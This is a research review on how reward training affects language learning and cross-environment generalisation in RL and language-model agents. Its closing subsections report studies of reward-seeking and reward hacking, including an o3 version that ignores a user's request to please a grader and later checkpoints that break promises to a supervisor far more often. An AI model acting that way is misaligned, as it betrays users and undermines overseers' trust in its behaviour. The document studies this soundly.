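LED-WM learned by prediction, but its narrow training games still limited its performance in stage 2 of Messenger. Varied training can help an agent that learns from reward. In *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023) rewarded an agent only for reaching the blue office in a building quickly. The agent began knowing no words and got no reward for looking at a sign that described where the office was. It still learned to find the sign, read it and walk straight to the right door. This is good evidence that an agent can learn language from a task that doesn't require it, although this agent didn't learn from the task reward alone.

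### An office that moves

Liu and colleagues set four conditions for their environment:

- It contains language.
- Understanding the language helps the agent earn more reward.
- The agent can also solve the task without language. An instruction-following task would fail this condition, because it forces the agent to learn words.
- The language comes in raw form, as an image of a sign rather than a list of words.

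A sign that never changes would not help the agent. An agent that cannot read has to find the blue office before it can discover what the sign means, and by then it knows where the office is. The information that a sign $S$ adds about a location $L$ is

$$I(L;S)=H(L)-H(L\mid S),$$

the agent's uncertainty before reading minus its uncertainty afterwards. If the office never moves, both terms are zero once the agent has found it. If the office is equally likely to be any of 12 rooms, an accurate sign provides $\log_2 12\approx 3.6$ bits.

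The researchers therefore shuffled the 12 rooms in each new building and changed the sign to match. Some signs gave the location directly, such as "the top left corner". Others described it relative to another room, so the agent had to find, for example, the office above the one to that room's left.

In each building the agent had one free episode to look around, followed by an episode that counted. In the second episode it earned 1 for entering the blue office and lost 0.1 for every step before that, so ten wasted steps cancelled the reward. Training aimed to maximise

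$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\,\tau}\big[V(\tau;\mu)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the building, $\tau$ is what the agent saw in the free episode, and $V$ is the reward it can then expect. The length of the free episode does not appear in this formula. An agent that opened every door while looking around could do just as well as one that read the sign.

Training an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one is called meta-reinforcement learning.

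### Learning where to look

Looking at the sign in the free episode helps the agent only if it can use what it saw, but it cannot learn to use the sign until it has looked at it. Early in training, the agent will often score poorly after visiting the sign, and so learn to go elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues used the DREAM algorithm from *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). DREAM avoids the problem by training two policies separately.

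1. Each training building has an identification number, which a network turns into a code $z$. A task policy receives $z$ and learns from the task reward to reach the blue office. A penalty on the amount of information in $z$ removes details that do not help, such as the positions of the other colours.
2. A decoder learns to predict $z$ from what the agent saw in the free episode.
3. An exploration policy controls the free episode. At each step it earns the improvement in the decoder's prediction, less a small cost $c$:

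$$r_t=\log q(z\mid\tau_{t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_t)-c.$$

4. A new building's number means nothing to the agent, so the task policy uses the decoder's estimate of $z$ instead.

Seeing the sign can improve the decoder's prediction more than seeing an empty corridor, so the exploration policy learns to go to the sign. The phrase "reward alone" is only partly accurate here. The task reward determined which information was useful, and nobody labelled any words. But the decoder learned to interpret the sign by making predictions, and the exploration policy was rewarded for gathering information rather than for reaching the office. The task policy, unlike the exploration policy, also trained on examples of the shortest route to the office.

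The researchers compared DREAM with three other algorithms in the same building, with stylised maps in place of written signs. RL² trains a single policy on the task reward over both episodes. VariBAD also trains the agent's memory to predict how the environment behaves and what it rewards, and IMPORT trains the memory to resemble a code for the building. None of the three learned to read the map. Their agents checked some of the offices but not all, and often entered the wrong one.

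These agents never learned the task. They used settings from the earlier DREAM paper and might have done better with further tuning. Even so, VariBAD's failure shows that adding a prediction objective does not always make a task learnable when reward alone is not enough. DREAM's success depended on what it predicted and how it used the prediction.

### New signs and new buildings

Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent could read signs it had not seen in training. They removed from training every sign containing "3rd office in the 2nd row", including those that used this office as a starting point for directions. The trained agent followed the removed signs about as well as the familiar ones.

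Longer directions were harder. The researchers trained the agent on signs with zero, one or three relative steps and tested it on signs with two. The agent reached the correct office only about 37% of the time, though choosing randomly among the 12 offices would succeed about 8% of the time. It reached the correct office or one next to it 80% of the time, so it probably followed part of the directions.

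In another test, the researchers doubled the distances between offices. The agent had practised in this stretched building only with maps, and had seen written signs only in the ordinary building. When the researchers put written signs in the stretched building, the agent went to the right office nearly 100% of the time, so it had not simply learned a fixed route for each sign.

The researchers also checked whether the agent recognised individual words or relied on something cruder, such as the length of the text. They froze the part of its network that processed signs and trained a small additional network to recover the words from its output. On new signs, the additional network had a perplexity of 1.1, where 1 would mean perfect certainty about every word. The perplexity was 4.65 when the sign-processing part was untrained.

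The agent also learned to read in a simpler 3D building with four offices. There the cost $c$ was zero, so learning to read did not depend on a penalty for long searches.

In tests with maps, the agent learned to read when it trained on 10 or more buildings, but not when it trained on five. With only five, it could identify the building by looking into a few offices, then recall where the blue office was. That strategy works perfectly in the training buildings but fails in a new one. The algorithm and the reward rule were the same in both cases, so the small number of buildings caused the overfitting.

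The agent's reading was still very limited, since every sign gave the location of an office. The tests covered new combinations of words and one change of layout, but no new uses of language such as questions or corrections. Liu and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

### Following unfamiliar instructions

Training agents to follow instructions tests ordinary task reward more directly. In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) trained agents to walk to one of four groups of objects in a 3D room. Instructions used words such as "few" and "those", or prepositions such as "above" and "between". The agents earned 10 points for reaching the right group and lost points for mistakes or for running out of time. Apart from the usual estimate of future reward, they were not trained to predict anything.

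Reward training was unreliable in these experiments, but what it did teach carried over to new instructions. One agent learned eight words such as "few" in 870,000 episodes. Another failed to learn eight prepositions in 3.5 million episodes, but succeeded after 2.18 million when it started with two prepositions and moved on to four and then eight. Training stopped once an agent succeeded 80% of the time. On instructions that combined familiar words in new ways, the agents that had learned their task scored 76% to 79%, almost as well as in training. The agent that had not learned the prepositions scored 25%, which is chance.

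The agents received each word as a separate code in a fixed position, so they did not have to work out which word described what.

In the 2019 study whose agent scored 97% on new colour-shape pairs, Hill and colleagues also trained by reward and looked for features of the environment that help an agent generalise. Their agent first learned to find many objects and to lift some of them. When then asked to lift objects it had only been trained to find, such as a helicopter, it did so almost perfectly. When it had to put an object on a bed or a tray, it succeeded over 90% of the time with objects it had previously only lifted.

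Negation was much harder. Each room held two objects, and an instruction such as "find not a box" meant the agent had to find the other one. The agent learned to find every object, but learned "not" with only some of them. The table shows how well it followed "not" instructions for the remaining objects, along with two comparisons that varied what the agent could see.

| Task | Training condition | Training instructions | New instructions |
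|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 6 objects | 100% | 40% |
| "Not" | 40 objects | 97% | 60% |
| "Not" | 100 objects | 91% | 78% |
| Putting an object on a bed | Flat grid, whole room in view | 99% | 40% |
| Putting an object on a bed | Flat grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting an object on a bed | 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |
| Choosing by colour and shape | One still image, no reward | 95% | 80% |
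| Choosing by colour and shape | Moving agent, trained by reward | 100% | 100% |

After training with six objects, the agent did worse than the 50% it would get by guessing. The researchers suspect that it learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects, which would not help with a new object. That interpretation worked less well when the agent trained with more objects. The agent's training score fell as its test score rose, so better transfer did not come from learning the training instructions more thoroughly.

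The position of the camera mattered more than whether the room was 3D. In the flat grid, a fixed camera showed the agent in a different place each time it moved. Centring the view on the agent raised the score from 40% to 60%, close to the result in the 3D room. The centred view also hid part of the room, so Hill and colleagues tried one large enough to show everything. The agent then scored 64%, so the hidden areas had not caused the improvement. When the view moves with the agent, something two squares to its right looks much the same from anywhere in the room, so the agent has less to relearn.

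When the choice depended on colour and shape, the agent in the flat grid scored 91% on new pairs. The six-point gap between this agent and the 3D agent could easily be chance, since each condition had only five agents.

The last comparison in the table changed both the training signal and the view. A network with almost the same design was trained on correct answers to pick the left or right object in a still image, and it generalised less well than the reward-trained agent. But the agent also saw each object from many angles as it moved, and Hill and colleagues attribute its advantage to these extra views. The comparison therefore does not show that reward is better than correct answers.

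Hill and colleagues also asked whether the regular structure of the instructions explained the transfer. In a flat grid with four objects of one kind and four of another, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each object of the correct kind, and the episode ended if it picked up a wrong one. One agent was told the correct kind. The other received no words and had to find out by choosing an object. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only episodes in which the first choice was right. Both agents did well above chance on new combinations of colour and shape, and the difference became negligible with more training. An agent can evidently learn to treat colour and shape separately without language, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

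### Variety or the signal?

In these experiments, training with more buildings and more objects helped skills carry over, even though the reward rule stayed the same. This supports the view that variety in training matters more than whether the signal is reward.

Variety also helps agents that learn from signals other than reward. The robot model in *π0.5* (2025) learned household tasks by imitation. Its developers trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations, but kept the number of distinct examples the same. Versions trained on more locations followed language better and completed more tasks in places they had not seen. This evidence is unusually clear because most experiments that add variety also add data.

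*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found a similar benefit for agents trained with reward. Its environment, Banyan, lets researchers control how many tasks an agent meets and how those tasks differ. More diverse tasks improved performance on both earlier and later sets of tasks, but they also made it harder for agents to keep learning as the tasks changed.

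The training signal can still make a large difference. DREAM and RL² trained in the same kind of building, and only DREAM learned to read. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reward with imitation for further training a robot model that follows language, and tested it with unseen objects, unseen containers and reworded instructions. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that study's reward-trained model generalised substantially better in both understanding and movement, but its training took far more resources. Part of that advantage may also come from variety, since trial and error takes a robot into situations that demonstrations leave out, as it did for Chaplot and colleagues' agents.

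### What a competent agent must contain

A mathematical result also gives reason to expect varied tasks to teach an agent about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher. The goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer.

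The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

$$P(\text{agent achieves }g)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }g).$$

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The bound applies to each goal separately, so a good average across goals does not satisfy it.

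Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$, with

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the largest possible error is about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101.

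The proof gives the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a mug with an unknown probability $p$. Before making 100 attempts, the robot must choose whether to aim for at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. A competent robot picks the more likely goal, so as $r$ increases, it switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$". If it switches at around $r=70$, then $p$ must be about 0.7. An agent that is not quite optimal may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

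The proof needs only about $n$ of these goals for each probability, so a fairly simple set of tasks can be enough to require predictive knowledge. Goals that concern only the next state are not enough. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all such goals even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the regret bound. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

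The theorem implies that an agent trained by reward may need predictive knowledge to do well on varied tasks. Reward and prediction are then partly two ways of getting the same knowledge. But the theorem assumes the agent is already competent. It does not show that training will produce a competent agent, and RL² never learned to read in buildings where reading would have helped. It also does not show that an agent uses that knowledge to plan.

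*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Cifuentes also points out that an agent can achieve the goals in the extended proof by moving at random after its first choice. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely. If the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state, it may not need to know the environment at all.

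Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent chooses actions from the current state alone and is not optimal, then for any fixed $\delta$ below 1 it will break the regret bound at some goal depth. This does not contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it makes very long goals an unrealistic test. They showed how to check individual transitions instead, since an agent may know some parts of its environment well and others badly.

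The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. A robot that meets the theorem's conditions in one kitchen could still fail in another.

Understanding language is a further step, because the theorem's goals are logical formulas that the agent can interpret from the start. A robot could predict exactly what will happen to every mug in the kitchen and still not understand a new sentence about mugs. If signs or spoken remarks are part of the environment, the robot's model must include what tends to follow them, but only for the ones that occur there.

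## Language-model agents tested outside their training environment

A language model can act as an agent if a program describes a situation to it in text and carries out the actions it writes. Unlike Liu and colleagues' agent, which had to learn to read while it learned to act, a language model can read the description from the start. Researchers can therefore train a model by reward in one text environment and test it directly in another. In one comparison, agents gained 15 to 79 points in the environment where they trained and about 3 points on average in other environments. A larger model that practised many kinds of office task improved on five outside benchmarks, two of them in software engineering, but reward was only part of its training.

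### The same task in different words

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) found that rewording the description of a familiar task, about the mildest change a tester can make, could undo much of what small language models had learned from reward.

They used two text environments. BabyAI-Text describes a small grid of objects that the agent has to explore, and TWC-Medium sets household tasks that take some common sense. In both, the model receives a prompt that contains the goal, the possible actions, what the agent observes and what it is carrying. The model does not write its action freely. For each possible action $a$, the program takes the probability $P(a\mid p)$ that the model gives to the words of that action after the prompt $p$, and then chooses among the actions with probabilities

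$$\pi(a\mid p)=\frac{P(a\mid p)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid p)^{1/|a'|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the action. The exponent keeps long actions from losing out just because they have more tokens.

The researchers wrote each prompt in four formats with the same information: separate lines, the same lines in a different order, XML-style tags, and ordinary prose. They then used rewards to train models on the separate-lines format. In TWC-Medium, training raised the success rate of Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters from at most 45% to more than 90%. Switching to prose lowered success by more than 30%. In BabyAI-Text, switching to tags caused a similar drop. Models with up to 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

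Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting. A policy overfits to its prompt if its expected reward is significantly lower when the same information is presented in some other format. These agents had learned their tasks, so the lower reward was a failure to transfer, even though the rooms, goals and actions were familiar.

The models were already sensitive to format before reward training. The researchers compared the smallest model's internal representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Before training, different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of 0.38, so the network grouped its inputs by format more than by content. Both figures were almost unchanged after reward training, which used a single format and so did not reward the network for grouping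 inputs differently.

One remedy was to give rewards in all four formats, which made success more even across them. It did not change the internal grouping, though, and the models no longer reached the peak they had reached with one format. The other remedy was a contrastive penalty, which pulls together the representations of one situation in different formats and pushes apart those of different situations. Let $z_i(s)$ be the representation of situation $s$ in format $i$, and let $s'$ be some other situation. Training then reduces

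$$\max\big(0,\;1+\|z_i(s)-z_j(s)\|^2-\|z_i(s)-z_i(s')\|^2\big)$$

along with the usual loss from reward. If two formats of one situation are at a squared distance of 5, and two situations in one format at a squared distance of 1, the penalty is 5. It reaches zero once the two situations are further apart than the two formats by a margin of at least 1.

The models with this penalty received rewards in only one format and were trained on the other three only through the penalty. The test then measured success in TWC-Medium with a fifth format that no model had been trained on.

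| Model | Reward in four formats | Reward in one format, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

The penalty worked less well in BabyAI-Text, where GPT-Neo still did worse with prose.

Aissi and colleagues also asked a model questions about the household environment, which the reward had not covered. On multiple-choice questions about which object suits a task, it scored 49% before training, 49% after reward training in one format, 50% with four formats, and 63% with the penalty. When it had to count the objects in a given place from a record of an episode, it scored 9%, 13%, 25% and 52%, in the same order. With reward alone, the model got much better at household tasks but hardly improved on the multiple-choice questions about them.

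All the trained versions had the same task reward, so reward training does not necessarily make an agent this dependent on one format. But nobody trained a version without reward, and a model that learned by copying good play in a single format might have overfitted just as badly.

### Five environments, one at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that added comments to HomeGrid, changed the whole environment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used five:

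- WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop and clicks on products to find one that fits a request;
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
- TextCraft, where it makes items as in the video game Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, where it does household tasks that may involve opening, heating or cleaning things;
- BabyAI, where it moves through a grid world and picks up or drops objects.

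The researchers started with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and used rewards to train a separate copy of each model for every environment. During training, each copy attempted every task eight times, and the training favoured attempts that scored above the average of the eight. They then tested each trained agent in all five environments. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter agents, averaged over eight attempts, with scores in the training environment in bold.

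| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

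Agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters gained between 14.9 and 78.6 points in the environment they were trained in. In the other four environments, the 3-billion-parameter agents gained 3.3 points on average and the 7-billion-parameter agents gained 3.4. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of an agent and an environment it wasn't trained in.

Gains varied widely between the test environments. The 7-billion-parameter agents that had trained in other environments gained 10.6 points on average in BabyAI, but less than 2 points on average in the other four. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills carry over more easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these require less background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA accept only exactly valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens," so an agent that has learned different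 commands gets no indication of what to change.

Even agents trained with an environment's feedback can have trouble responding to it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo et al., 2026) shows a reward-trained agent in ALFWorld repeating an invalid action and getting the same failure message until it ran out of steps.

### From search to shopping

The largest gain outside a training environment was in shopping, after training on search. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points and the smaller model's by 7.7. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the larger model originally pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, got many irrelevant products, and chose one from the wrong category. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked out the relevant information from the long pages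 it got back.

Here an agent learned to write good search queries, which is a use of language, from rewards for correct answers, and it could apply that skill to a different task. Transfer in the other direction was smaller, with training in WebShop raising SearchQA scores by only about 2 points for either model. Shopping may not require queries as precise as hard questions do, though the researchers did not test this.

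An agent trained in ALFWorld had more trouble with search than one trained in SearchQA. When its first query failed on one SearchQA question, it kept sending nearly identical queries and giving the same answers. The SearchQA agent also failed at first on that question, but then made its queries more specific and found the answer.

### A list of available actions

The sharpest drop came after training on BabyAI, when the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, well below its score without any reward training.

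BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list. An agent can earn rewards in BabyAI by picking the most suitable action from the list, without having to work out which actions are possible. WebShop does not provide a list, and the agent often failed to produce a usable action there. This shortcut is like the one in the red-ball example, except that it relies on the environment's interface rather than its objects.

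Other results fit this explanation less well. The smaller model also trained in BabyAI with the same list, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model did slightly better in TextCraft and ALFWorld after training in BabyAI, though these environments, like WebShop, have no list. Xi and colleagues inspected their agents' behavior but did not test the explanation directly by retraining an agent without the list.

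Training in BabyAI, a grid world, as a second environment had a similar effect. An agent that had first trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. An agent that had first trained in WebShop kept nearly the same score there after the BabyAI training, at 86.4. The BabyAI training seems to have hurt WebShop performance only for the agent that had not trained there.

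### Harder tasks and further environments

Skills carried over much better when the environment stayed the same. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the original 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training that model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks instead raised it only slightly more, to 81.4. In SearchQA, training on easy questions helped less, raising the score on hard questions from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard questions.

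In most cases, training on easy tasks and then hard ones worked best. On hard TextCraft tasks, the larger model scored 47.4 after easy training, 57.3 after hard training and 64.0 after easy then hard training. Agents also became more direct; after training on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model needed 4.2 turns per episode instead of 10.8.

The researchers then trained the larger model in one environment and then a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model forgot little, losing an average of 2.0 points in the first environment. After moving from WebShop to TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the move. The largest loss was 9.3 points, when the model moved from TextCraft to SearchQA.

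In Xi and colleagues' experiments, agents trained in one environment and then a second scored higher in the second than agents trained only there in 5 of the 20 pairs, but 2.3 points lower on average. These results are a little less favourable than the paper's claim that sequential training "matches or exceeds" training in the second environment alone. Practice in one environment therefore gave the agents little lasting advantage in the next, though it did no great harm.

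These agents gained an average of 3.8 points in the three environments that each had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points for agents trained in a single environment, so adding a second environment helped only a little. The order of training also mattered. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10 points higher in ALFWorld, than agents that trained in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a suitable environment to start with.

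Training in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed, gave good results in all of them but left no environment for testing transfer.

The study found limited transfer, but it doesn't show that learning from reward was the cause, because every agent learned that way. Agents trained on recordings of good play in the same environments might have transferred more or less, and so might agents that also learned to predict the results of their actions. The study also covers only one family of fairly small models, and the researchers did little to tune the training.

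### What a held-out split can miss

Researchers often draw a held-out test from the training environment. The BabyAI agent did well on such a test, where its score on new grid-world tasks rose from 67.0 to 88.8, but its score in the online shop fell sharply.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a test can mislead. An agent may earn rewards by exploiting a quirk of its environment, such as how the tools format their replies, how the tasks are worded, or what the automatic grader overlooks. The held-out tasks use the same tools, templates and grader, so an agent that relies on the quirk scores as well on them as one that has learned the intended skill. In the same way, the three policies in the red-ball example all scored 100% until the test showed a red box. Adding more held-out tasks of the same kind makes the score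 more precise but does not distinguish the two agents. Tasks written by other people, with different graders, can distinguish them if the new tasks lack the quirk.

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems and web browsers. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 steps with tools. A program graded the final state of the files and accounts against a list of criteria.

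The model rarely solved these tasks at first, so a reward for complete success would have given it little to learn from. The researchers began with imitation, using 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained the model by reward on the same 363 tasks. Let $g$ be the share of the grader's criteria that an attempt met. An attempt that met at least half of them received $g$ as its reward. Any other attempt received the larger of $g$ and an effort score,

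$$e=0.05\min(n,6)+0.05\,[\text{ended normally}]+0.05\,[\text{used several different tools}],$$

where $n$ is the number of tool calls and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

An agent that made six calls with several tools and then stopped normally could earn 0.40 without meeting any criteria, the same as it would earn for meeting four out of ten. The effort score therefore trained the agent to start and finish tasks, and only the rest of the reward encouraged it to do them correctly. In a trial with four attempts per task, the model fully solved 16.8% of the tasks at least once but received some reward on 82.7% of them.

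An earlier version of the training rewarded the opening parts of an attempt, and the policy became better at earning those rewards instead of finishing the task. The researchers replaced them with one reward for the whole attempt.

### Results on outside benchmarks

The table gives the share of tasks the model completed, or the benchmark's own score, before and after the whole training process.

| Test | Kind of task | Before | After |
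|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | The same family as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping a user with, for example, an airline or shop | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in existing software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work on a command line | 44.9% | 47.7% |

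The held-out set had only 40 tasks, so the 17.5-point gain amounts to seven more tasks solved. Gains on the outside benchmarks ranged from 2.8 to 9.6 points. Mehta and colleagues used no tasks or graders from these benchmarks in training, and did not use the outside scores to set the reward or choose which version to report.

The largest gain outside the training environment was on Toolathlon, the benchmark closest to the training tasks. The Surge AI collection was inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, and the researchers had looked at Toolathlon results when choosing which models to use. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tools. The effort score may also have helped, because an agent that starts and finishes more tasks will probably solve a few more of them. On Toolathlon's office tasks, the original model scored zero in an earlier evaluation, and the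 trained model scored 16.5%.

The software benchmarks give better evidence of transfer because the training contained no software engineering. After training, the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and less often looked up information it already had. Its changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

Mehta and colleagues found similar habits in office work. In one Toolathlon task, the model had to calculate how often clicks led to store visits. The original model divided clicks by visits and got rates above 100%, while the trained model inferred that the clicks came first and divided visits by clicks. The researchers found such examples by having another language model analyse pairs of attempts, then checking its reports against the records. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

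The model received no direct reward for running tests or understanding what a table column means, but it may have learned to do both from the Kimi K2.6 recordings. Since Mehta and colleagues did not test the imitation and reward stages separately, it is unclear how much of the transfer came from reward. They also trained only one model once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that tasks like those it sells teach general skills.

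These results look better than those of Xi and colleagues, but the two studies differ in many ways. Mehta and colleagues' model was more than 17 times as large, practised a wider range of tasks, and learned partly by imitation, and any of these differences could explain the better results. Even so, the study shows that an agent can improve outside its training environment when a task reward is a major part of its training.

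### Learning what the grader wants

Agents may also carry over a strategy that developers do not want. A model could learn to work out what its grader checks and then do that in any environment. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. An agent that spins a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it is not reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that solves a programming task properly only because it expects the grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

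The difference matters for following instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a hand-picked example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. The user asked for an odd number, but extra data in the prompt showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model understood the request but disregarded it to satisfy the grader.

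Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one experiment, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then took the same test, in which they could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior must come from the documents.

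They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might not believe the statement, or might recognise it as a test and behave accordingly.

The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, using versions of o3 from early and late in the same reward training.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
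|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preference far more closely. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions of o3 again sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied by test. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

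Training a model to cheat also strengthened the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained in reward hacking.

### Can variety make this worse?

More varied training exposes many shortcuts, but it may not expose reward-seeking. Adding rooms with two red objects exposes a policy that reads only the colour word, but a policy that correctly works out what the grader rewards earns full reward in those rooms and any others the designers add. Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalise a strategy that always produces the rewarded behaviour.

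Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reward training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If an agent trains for 1,000 episodes in one room, a habit that works only in that room and a strategy that works everywhere can each be rewarded in up to 1,000 episodes. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 rooms, a habit specific to one room can be rewarded in only ten, while the general strategy can still be rewarded in all 1,000. The general strategy can then become more common than the habits even if it started out much rarer, provided that what the agent learns about it in one room carries over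 to the next. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking in the model can start out rarer and still become dominant if training is sufficiently diverse.

Training in varied environments also favours reading the whole instruction, because that works in every environment. Variety can therefore promote both understanding and reward-seeking, and a good score on an outside benchmark does not fully distinguish between them, because that benchmark also has a grader. Nothing in Mehta and colleagues' results suggests that their model was reward-seeking. But they designed their outside tests to catch models that exploit one environment's quirks, and a model that could infer what any grader rewards would pass them.

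The evidence that reward training increases reward-seeking comes mostly from one run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. The increase did not appear in Olmo 3, so the one seen in o3 may depend on the model, the amount of reward training, or what its graders rewarded.

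## Rewards for correct mathematics and the quality of conversation

Developers often train language models with rewards on mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. Most users want a model to explain, advise or write, and no program can check whether an email is tactful. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on mathematics improves conversation, and the reverse. Rewarding a small model for correct mathematics greatly improved its conversation. Training it on chat prompts instead improved its conversation more than twice as much, and improved its mathematics nearly as much as the mathematics training did. Both versions learned from reward, so the gap in conversation must come from what the reward measured and which requests the training covered.

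### Two ways to score a response

If $x$ is a problem, $y$ the model's response and $a(x)$ the known answer, the verifiable reward is

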